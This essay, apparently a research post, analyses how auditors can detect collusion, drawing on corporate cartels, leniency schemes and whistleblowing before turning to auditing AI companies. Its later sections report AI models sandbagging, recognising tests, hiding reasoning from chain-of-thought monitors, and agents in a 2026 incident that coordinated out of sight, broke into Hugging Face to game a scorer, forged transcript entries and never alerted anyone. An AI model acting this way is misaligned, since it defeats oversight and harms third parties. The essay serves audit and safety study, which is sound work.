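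A supplier can also give a false confirmation without colluding. Shanmugaratnam's brother, the sole director of another Singapore company, pleaded guilty to failing to use reasonable diligence when he signed letters to Wirecard (Singapore Police Force, *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence*, 2024). The family connection is a reason for auditors to check how the parties that confirm a company's figures are related.

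Wirecard's customers and partners also contributed to the problem. According to the indictment in a Munich trial, the company booked most of its invented business through three partner firms in Singapore, Dubai and the Philippines (finanzen.at, *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht*, 2026). Markus Braun, the former chief executive, denies involvement.

This kind of collusion is possible in AI, but no cloud provider is publicly known to have confirmed a lab's false compute figures. Providers may still have a stake in the answer, since Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. These investments make them weaker as independent sources than a supplier with nothing to gain, though they don't show that anyone would lie.

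### Rivals who hold down the standard

A regulator who doesn't know what a company could achieve can compare it with similar companies. The economist Andrei Shleifer analysed this method, called yardstick competition, in 1985. In his model, the regulator sets each company's price according to the average costs of the others. A company's own costs don't affect its price, so it keeps whatever it saves by cutting them and has a good reason to become more efficient.

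An AI regulator could use the same idea to set a minimum testing time. Suppose each of four companies must test a new model for at least as long as the average of the other three. If all four agree to test for two weeks, the minimum is two weeks and everyone passes. If one refuses and tests for eight weeks, the minimum for each of the others rises to four weeks (the average of 2, 2 and 8), and they fail.

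The choice of yardstick therefore affects how many companies must join the agreement. If the regulator used the median of the other three, the colluders' minimum would stay at two weeks despite the one strict company. If the regulator used the longest time, the strict company would raise their minimum to eight weeks. Thomas Tangerås showed in 2002 that a regulator who expects collusion can still benefit from comparing companies, though less than if the companies competed.

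Five German carmakers coordinated in this way on cleaning diesel exhaust. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Injecting more AdBlue can remove more of them, and a larger tank lets drivers go further between refills. The European Commission found in *Case AT.40178* (2021) that Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche had coordinated their AdBlue tank sizes and the distances between refills from June 2009 to October 2014. They had also exchanged their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption.

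The Commission concluded that the carmakers had the technology to clean better than the law required but avoided competing on it. It fined Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, €502 million and BMW €373 million, according to its press release, reprinted as EACCNY's *Antitrust*. BMW responded in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that its tanks were much larger than the agreed sizes and that the Commission had recognised this.

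The case is separate from the scandal over defeat devices, software that cheated emissions tests. The Commission saw no sign that the companies had coordinated on defeat devices, and it didn't decide whether their cars met the emission limits. An auditor checking only for compliance could therefore have passed all five companies. Comparing them with each other wouldn't have shown how much cleaner the cars could have been, because the companies' collusion had influenced the comparison.

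Rivals can cooperate in some ways without holding standards down. The Commission saw no reason to pursue the carmakers over a standard filler neck for AdBlue, or over shared minimum quality requirements that each company could exceed. The same distinction would be useful in AI. Companies that agree to test every model for at least six weeks can still test for longer, but an agreement to test for no more than six weeks deprives the auditor of examples of longer testing.

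No public evidence shows that AI companies have secretly agreed to hold down a safety standard. Standards can also fall without an agreement, because each company saves money by doing less. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An auditor who measures companies only against each other would miss such a decline, whether or not they colluded. Measuring each company against a fixed requirement, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks on a model's safeguards, avoids this problem.

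### Companies that share the auditor's questions

Meta, acting alone, worked out which searches regulators would run in its Ad Library. Several companies could learn an auditor's methods faster by pooling what they see. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 secret test questions and picks 200 at random for each audit. After one audit, a company knows 20% of the questions. If five companies are each audited once and share their logs, together they know about 67%, and ten companies would know about 89%.

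The simplest remedy is to use each question only once, but good questions are expensive to write. An auditor can also plant tracer questions, which go to only one company. Suppose company A received 50 tracers, and company B's model normally answers 40% of such questions correctly. If B's model later gets 35 of the 50 right, the auditor has strong evidence of a leak, because the chance of getting at least 35 right by luck is less than one in 10,000. The auditor still wouldn't know whether A or somebody on the audit team had leaked the questions.

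Another option is to make leaked information less useful. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies a platform whose auditor uses software to score how harmful each recommended post is. Two posts with the same meaning can get different scores. Suppose "I hate women" scores 0.9 and a reworded version scores 0.1. A platform that recommends only the reworded version cuts its harm score by almost 90%, though users see just as much hate.

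Burnat and Davidson propose grouping posts with the same meaning and giving every post the highest score in its group. Both versions then score 0.9, so knowing which wording the software misses no longer helps. In their constructed example, the auditor accepts an average score of up to 0.20. A platform that passes with the group scores can show harmful posts at most 23.5% of the time, while passing with the original scores gives no useful limit.

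This guarantee covers anything a single platform does with the published groups, as long as the groups are correct. Burnat and Davidson leave out wordings that aren't in the groups, as well as settings with several platforms.

It is well documented that public test questions often end up in AI models' training data, but this doesn't require an agreement between companies. Companies pooling an auditor's secret questions is so far only a possibility. Companies also have good reasons to share dangerous prompts, since a company that knows about an attack can block it.

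### Asking separately

Colluders may agree on a total without agreeing on the details behind it. An auditor can pick ten random hours and ask the lab and the provider, separately and at the same time, whether the chips were running at more than half their capacity in each. If both parties have to invent their answers, and each pair of answers has a 50% chance of matching, all ten pairs will match about once in 1,000 attempts.

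Comparing the two parties' answers won't reveal collusion if both read from the same invented file. The auditor should also ask about things such a file probably leaves out, like who repaired a particular fault. Requiring both parties to send the auditor daily commitments to their ledgers helps too, because they would have to coordinate the false entries every day. The more detail they have to invent, the more employees they will probably need to involve.

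### Paying the first to confess

Daimler took part in the carmakers' agreement but avoided a fine of about €727 million because it told the Commission about the agreement. The Commission's policy of reducing or cancelling fines for companies that confess is called leniency. Volkswagen confessed later and had its fine reduced by 45% for cooperating, while BMW got no leniency reduction.

An auditor could create a similar incentive with deposits. Suppose two companies each deposit 30 with the auditor before the audit, and then give matching false figures. If both stay silent, each gains 10. If one reports the deal first, it gets its own deposit back and receives the other's. If both report at once, a coin toss decides which counts as first, so each gains zero on average. In the table, A's result comes first.

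| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 10, 10 | −30, 30 |
| A reports | 30, −30 | 0, 0 |

Reporting is better for A whatever B does, because 30 is more than 10 and zero is more than −30. The same is true for B. Each company can therefore expect the other to report, and neither gains by starting the deal.

Some of the best evidence on leniency comes from a 2009 paper by Nathan Miller. In 1993 the US Department of Justice began guaranteeing leniency to the first member of a cartel that confessed before an investigation. Miller found that the number of cartels discovered rose just after the change and then fell below its earlier level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Using a model, he estimated that the detection rate rose by about 60% and the formation rate fell by about the same percentage. But nobody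 can count undiscovered cartels, so cartels getting better at hiding could explain part of the later fall.

Immunity from fines may also be too small a reward for confessing. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* notes that leniency gives Daimler little help against customers who sue for damages. An AI company that confessed to an auditor would have to admit its own violation and might face similar lawsuits.

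### Can a side agreement restore trust between colluders?

The two companies can protect their deal with a second pair of deposits. Suppose each puts 40 into a secret account, and a company that reports alone loses its 40 to the other. If one company stays silent, the other now earns 30 − 40 = −10 by reporting and 10 by staying silent. If one company reports, the other earns 0 by reporting too and −30 + 40 = 10 by staying silent. Each company therefore earns more by staying silent, whatever the other does.

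Courts won't enforce such a contract, but software can. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, study a client who pays two cloud companies to run the same computation and compares the answers. The companies could save money by sending the same invented answer. Dong and colleagues wrote three smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules:

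- In the Prisoner's contract, each cloud company pays a deposit. If the answers differ, a trusted third party repeats the computation, and an honest company receives the cheat's deposit minus the cost of the check.
- In the Colluder's contract, the two companies secretly promise to send the same false answer. The one that starts the deal pays the other a bribe, and a company that sends a different answer loses a second deposit.
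- In the Traitor's contract, the client promises immunity and a reward to the first company that reports the deal.

The Traitor's contract works because the Colluder's contract can penalize a company only for its public answer. The reporting company gives the agreed false answer in public and sends the correct one to the client in private. The two public answers match, so the Colluder's contract returns the second deposit. In the simpler example, the reporter again gains 30 instead of 10.

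A company that makes a false report pays for the check, so it has no reason to invent a deal. The client doesn't pay extra for the reward, which comes from the deposits of the two companies that cheated. Dong and colleagues prove that nobody would start a deal under these rules, as long as the companies care only about profit and the deposits are large enough. For the Prisoner's contract, the deposit must exceed the cost of the computation plus the cost of the check. Running each contract on the Ethereum blockchain cost less than $1.

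I suspect that colluders could still get around this with a side agreement that destroys both secret deposits whenever the client checks matching answers. A company that reported would then gain 30 but lose 40. Random checks are a good defence. If the auditor checks 20% of matching answers anyway, silence earns 10 in 80% of cases and loses both deposits, 70 in total, in the other 20%. That is an average loss of 6, so the deal isn't worth making.

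The proof also requires a third party who can find the right answer. This is realistic when anyone with the same program can repeat the computation, but harder for a hidden training run, where the third party would have to inspect the cluster. Large deposits also tie up a lot of money, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge.

### When the parties expect to work together again

Dong and colleagues leave repeated dealings to future work, but a lab and its cloud provider may work together for years. Suppose staying silent earns each company 10 every year, while reporting earns the deposit of 30 once and ends the arrangement. If the companies discount future income at 10% a year, staying silent indefinitely is worth 110 to each. The deposit would have to exceed 110 to make reporting attractive.

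A provider that reports a lab may lose lawful business worth more than the reward. If it earns $200 million a year from the lab, a $30 million reward won't persuade it to report. The report is also hard to keep secret, because with only two parties involved, the lab would know who made it. Random checks give the provider some cover, because a check could be routine rather than prompted by a report.

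### The people who know

A company may have good reasons to stay silent that one of its employees doesn't share. In 2010 Dyck, Morse and Zingales published a study of who had uncovered 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%. In healthcare, where employees can often claim a reward for exposing fraud against the government, they revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% elsewhere. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

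Suppose 20 people at a lab and its provider know about a hidden training run, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.98^20 = 33%.

Over five years, the chance that at least one of the 20 people reports the collusion rises to 87%. If the companies limit the secret to five people, the yearly chance is 10%. If each person's yearly chance of reporting doubles to 4%, the yearly chance for 20 people rises to 56%.

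The independence assumption matters a lot, because the 20 people may share a manager, lawyers and a fear of losing their shares. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody dares to speak, and in the tenth each person has a 20% chance of doing so. Each person's average chance of speaking is still 2% a year, but the average yearly chance that anyone reports falls from 33% to 10%.

Insiders also make leniency more effective. In the example of repeated dealings, a 33% yearly chance of exposure reduces the value of staying silent indefinitely from 110 to about 25, even if exposure only ends the deal, so reporting for 30 is again the better choice.

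US law already offers large rewards to some whistleblowers. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. An AI employee could qualify for reporting that a company had deceived its investors or a government customer, but probably not for reporting a hidden training run that broke only a voluntary commitment. The bounty that Brundage and colleagues propose for disclosing unreported computing power would reward some reports that don't qualify under these laws.

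Protection against retaliation is also incomplete. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which former employees could lose vested equity for criticising the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the act, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on a cluster, or a billing clerk at the cloud provider, would probably have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

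The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people, including those who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and the AI Act extends it to reports of breaches of the act. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, had not become law by the end of that year.

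## What changes when the audited party is an AI system?

Even if an AI company keeps accurate logs and gives its auditors full access, the model they are testing may lead them to a false conclusion. A capable model may underperform in a test, behave differently when it recognises one, or falsify the records of its own actions. Copies of a model may also work together while the auditors assume each is working alone.

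The limit on clean reports still applies, but c is now the chance that a dangerous model hides the danger. If half of dangerous models succeeded in hiding it, a clean report would favour safety by at most 2 to 1, even if everyone at the company were honest.

### Can auditors tell when a model is underperforming?

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can recognise a model that is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. The researchers, from FAR.AI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to find the sandbaggers among them.

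The red team had trained two of the five models to be sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, a sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, which proved that it had a hidden ability. The other three models were benign, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

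The blue team had three or four people and didn't know the password. It first spent 160 person-hours on methods that leave the model unchanged, then 80 more on methods that train it.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers | Missed sandbagging, and benign models looked suspicious because of their odd habits |
| Prompting the models to do better | Unreliable |
| Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity | Correctly pointed to one sandbagger on many tests, but also raised false alarms |
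| Training on correct answers to the same test | Restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but sometimes improved benign models too |
| Training on other tests, or training the model not to refuse | Neither removed nor revealed the sandbagging |

In the first phase, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three benign models and missed a sandbagger. Training helped it find that sandbagger, but it still got only two of the five right, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

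Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. One correct demonstration was enough to restore a sandbagger's performance. But if a model's score rises from 40% to 60% after such training, the model may have been hiding its ability, or it may have just learned what kind of answer the test requires. Suppose one model in ten sandbags, and training raises the scores of every sandbagger and 30% of benign models. Then only 27% of the models that improve are sandbaggers.

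An auditor often doesn't need to know which explanation is right. If the company has to add safeguards once a model scores 50%, the auditor can use the 60% score without deciding whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that, for now, developers train their models on the test itself to remove any sandbagging.

This requires permission to train the model, which an auditor with black-box access doesn't have. It also requires correct answers, and perhaps nobody has these for a task that is harder than anything people can do. The experiment used tests with clear right answers, and passwords may be easier to train away than sandbagging that a model develops by itself. The experiment also can't give a detection rate for real audits, because it used ten models (five of them in a practice game) and one blue team.

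### Tests that the model recognises

A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in their study, would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a lot since then, so the current figure is probably higher.

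AI companies now check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers, for signs that it recognises it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) distinguishes two behaviours. In "verbalized metagaming", the model writes about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. In "oversight gaming", it also acts on this reasoning in a way that makes the test result less meaningful.

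OpenAI stresses that it measures only the metagaming that Astra writes down. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of tests. If it writes this down four times out of five, the measured rate is 8%, and if it does so one time in five, the rate is 2%. The measured rate may therefore fall because the model writes less about the grader, even if it recognises just as many tests. Astra does seem to adapt what it writes. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI found in one test that merely telling Astra about a monitor could change how much reasoning it wrote.

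An AI system may behave differently in tests than in real use, which limits what auditors can conclude from a perfect score. In one test, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, and planted a forbidden shortcut near each one. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting, while its successor, Astra, never did. OpenAI warns that this doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. Normally, 300 runs without a violation would let an auditor say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%. But that is the rate in tests, and it applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both.

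### How far can auditors trust written reasoning?

Reading a model's chain of thought has been one of the best ways to learn why it did something. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI measured how well models could control what they write in their chain of thought and concluded that this ability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

By September OpenAI was more worried. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI's testers pushed the model to evade the monitors, it could underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes escaped detection on sabotage tasks. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring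 "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported.

Forkast, a secondary source, reports that Astra scored 60.9% on controlling its chain of thought, up from 16.1% for Sol. It also reports that when testers told Astra to evade a monitor that read only its chain of thought, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of violations. If the chance of a violation was 10% before monitoring, a clean result from a monitor that catches 11% of violations lowers that chance only to 9.0%.

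Those tests show what Astra can do when told to hide, but not how often it would hide unprompted. Suppose a misbehaving model tried to hide half the time, and the monitor caught 99% of violations when it didn't try. A clean result would then lower the chance of a violation from 10% to 4.8%. Nobody has a good estimate of how often a misbehaving model would actually try to hide, and the better a model hides, the harder this is to estimate.

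OpenAI also argues that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning less likely to act against the intentions of its developers and users. Part of the evidence comes from a simulation of coding work inside the company, where Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI identified this misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, and Astra writes fewer incriminating things there. If the judge caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 38% of Astra's, the number of flags would fall this much without any improvement in behaviour. Such a large drop in the detection rate seems unlikely when nobody is telling the model to hide, so the improvement is probably at least partly real, but its size is uncertain.

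Evidence from a model's actions avoids this problem. OpenAI placed models near a simulated message board that contained improper instructions. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. Astra may have recognised the test, but it can't have got this result just by writing less.

Auditors may have even less reasoning to read in future models. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass internal data through the same layers several times, so the model can do more of its work without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

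### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Instead, some of them found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings:

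- About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.
- About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.
- Most seem to have joined to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended.
- Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.
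- In three to six transcripts, an agent considered alerting a person. None did.

The last finding is relevant to any plan that relies on one AI agent reporting another. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had even a 0.25% chance of reporting the attack, the chance of at least one report would have been 95%. But about 95% of the agents ran on the same internal research model, so their choices were far from independent, and their silence is closer to one observation than to 1,200. Some agents also wrote that they had no way to reach anyone.

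Communication between agents also makes ordinary test scores less reliable. If 1,200 independent runs have a success rate of 20%, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points. If all the agents instead copied their solutions from ten of them, the standard error would be about 13 points, though the recorded scores would look the same.

OpenAI's own technical report, published on the same day as METR's, shows that the company's monitoring had produced warnings. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents that were using internal software as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A second alert on 5 July revealed that agents had taken control of that software. OpenAI fixed the flaw they had used and resumed the tests on 7 July. It detected the later activity only on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning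 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. An auditor who estimates how often monitoring catches violations should therefore also count the alerts that people misjudge.

### What the investigators could and couldn't see

The investigators had unusually good access. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

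The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to request data from the company. They also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

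OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It also acknowledges a conflict of interest: the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but the conflict is relevant when judging the report's tone.

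The first set of transcripts was a poor basis for conclusions. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. To check the set, they took random messages from the message board and looked in the set for the agent that wrote each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity. It then used a simpler, broader search to supply 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

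The investigators repeated the check with 100 random messages. They found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and the probable author of six more, but could not explain the last one. The method is the same as comparing an agent's log with a mail gateway's. METR concludes that its transcripts include the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and a bit over 90% of the activity itself. With one failure in 100, we can be 95% confident that the first figure is at least 95%, so "well over 95%" is a best estimate and the true figure could be a little lower.

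The check can't find agents that communicated only through other channels, although METR thinks those channels carried a small minority of the messages. The board's records may also be incomplete. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and saw none succeed, but OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained further control over its systems.

### Did the agents falsify the records?

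METR found that the agents had created false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. All the cases it found were small and obvious experiments. METR can't rule out more sophisticated forgeries, which would be harder to notice, but if they existed it would have expected to find some intermediate cases too.

OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This seems to contradict METR, but OpenAI may be referring only to stored logs. In that case its statement would be correct, since METR found no agent that had successfully changed an entry after the system stored it. Neither report explains the difference.

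A hash chain wouldn't have exposed these false entries, because they were already false when the system recorded them. This could happen even if everyone at the company was honest, so an auditor who works with a capable agent's transcripts should ask whether the agent could influence what the system recorded.

### AI agents as the auditor's analysts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, one person reading about 20,000 tokens an hour would need about 65 working years to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They checked samples by hand, but the agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators often had to trust the agents' work.

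The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. METR believes that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such errors. The check for missing transcripts also relied on an AI analyst, so a wrong match would make the data look more complete than it was.

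METR also found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that wrote up the case didn't make clear that the agent's action was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

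Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR didn't notice Sol lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. METR also worries that reading about agents helping each other might have made an AI analyst more inclined to do the same.

### Is "collusion" the right word?

The agents on the message board colluded, in the sense that they coordinated while their testers treated their results as separate. Their messages prove this regardless of what they intended. Many also wrote that they wanted to help their "peers", and some gave up their own chance of success to help.

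The AI analysts' leniency is different because nothing suggests they coordinated with the agents they reviewed. Two copies of a model can make the same excuses because they share training. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models tended to rate their own writing above other texts that people considered equally good, which doesn't require coordination either. "Shared bias" better describes the leniency of an AI analyst like Sol unless evidence of coordination turns up. It is a common-cause failure, like the correlated errors of AI judges.

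An auditor can test an AI analyst for favouritism by varying who the misconduct is attributed to. Suppose the analyst reads 200 transcripts of similar misconduct, half labelled as the work of another copy of itself and half as the work of a human contractor. If it reports 60 of the transcripts labelled as the copy's and 80 of those labelled as the contractor's, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the analyst favours copies of itself. If it reports 60 in both groups, it is too lenient whatever the label. Neither result would show that the analyst had colluded with anyone.

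The auditor's next step depends on whether an AI analyst shares a bias with the agents it reviews or is coordinating with them. A different model or a human reader may correct a shared bias. If the analyst is coordinating with the agents, the auditor also has to find and close the channel between them. That channel may be the agents' own messages, which the analyst has to read to do its job.

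## What do the audits now under way at AI companies rely on?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies let outside assessors work in their offices as "embedded evaluators". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised such evaluators "employee-like access", according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models through an external interface before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company developing the model, such as whether it monitors every agent its staff run. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, but those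 tests don't show how a company monitors its own agents.

Companies also controlled what outsiders could publish. When METR reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on an open model in 2025, a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post for OpenAI's approval (METR, 2025). OpenAI also told METR which kinds of recommendations were in scope.

### What OpenAI's four assessors may examine

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms at length:

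- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developers' intentions. The claims are that training didn't encourage it, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can query saved versions of the model and read records of its training, its tests and the monitoring. A second assessment, of the monitors themselves, depends on an agreement about its scope.
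- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. The two sides also intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers.

These are real investigations by capable organisations, but their scopes are narrow. METR will examine a run that OpenAI has told it about, so even a perfect result couldn't rule out undisclosed runs. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR proposed. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote in that proposal, published in October, that assessors of unreleased models would ideally have the same access as an employee who studies similar questions, including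 access to training code and simulation tools. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

OpenAI had set itself a wider goal two months earlier. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted outsiders to assess its safety cases, including whether staff had followed the conditions of a safety case. According to thezvi, none of the first four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

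### Records from a monitor with known gaps

METR and Redwood Research had already examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

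OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes when they published their summary.

The pilot shows that outsiders with access to the code can find holes that they would probably miss by testing a model from outside. The holes it found also limit what the later assessments can prove. Apollo's claim that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use depends partly on the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. If an agent hid its actions from the monitors before the fixes, Apollo could read every flag and still miss those actions. To look for them, Apollo would need to search records that the agents couldn't influence, such as network logs from a separate system, without relying on the flags.

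### Who speaks to the assessors

OpenAI selects the employees that Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In an NPR report republished by WXPR, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none has access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

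That option helps an assessor who knows whom to ask for, but it is much less useful for hearing from an engineer who has noticed something odd and wants to mention it quietly, because the company knows about the conversation in advance.

Apollo also can't publish what it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo can still use interviews to decide where to look, but without supporting records they are weak evidence for its public report.

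### What OpenAI may keep back

Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

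This promise is hard to check from outside, because Apollo can't read a withheld file to see why OpenAI withheld it. Even honest withholding can weaken a clean report. Suppose OpenAI withholds 10% of its records for security reasons, and a violation would show up in only one record. If violations are no more common in the withheld records than elsewhere, a clean report is at most 10 times as likely when there was no violation as when there was one. If half of all violations are in the withheld records, perhaps because these concern the most capable unreleased models, a clean report is at most twice as likely.

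Training data and logs matter for a similar reason. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reported an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, in which a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Without the training data, an assessor can't tell whether the company trained the model for that test.

OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, from its two public reports, but Apollo may describe how the removals affect its conclusions. METR and Redwood didn't have this right in the summer pilot. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

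A public report is much more informative to readers if the assessor has the right to disclose redactions. Suppose the chance of a violation is 10% before the assessment, assessors find 80% of violations, and the company removes half of those findings from the public report. If the removals are secret, a report without findings leaves a 6.3% chance of a violation. If the assessor has to mark each removal, and companies without violations remove nothing, a report with no findings and no marked removals leaves a 2.2% chance. In practice, companies without violations also have secrets to remove, so a marked removal doesn't prove a violation, but it shows readers that the report is incomplete.

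### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers broader access, with company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

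METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has given up the right to block them and can request the removal of only narrow categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may describe these removals in general terms and say whether it considers them justified.

METR is so far the only assessor with these rights. Anthropic is creating three tiers of assessors. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission.

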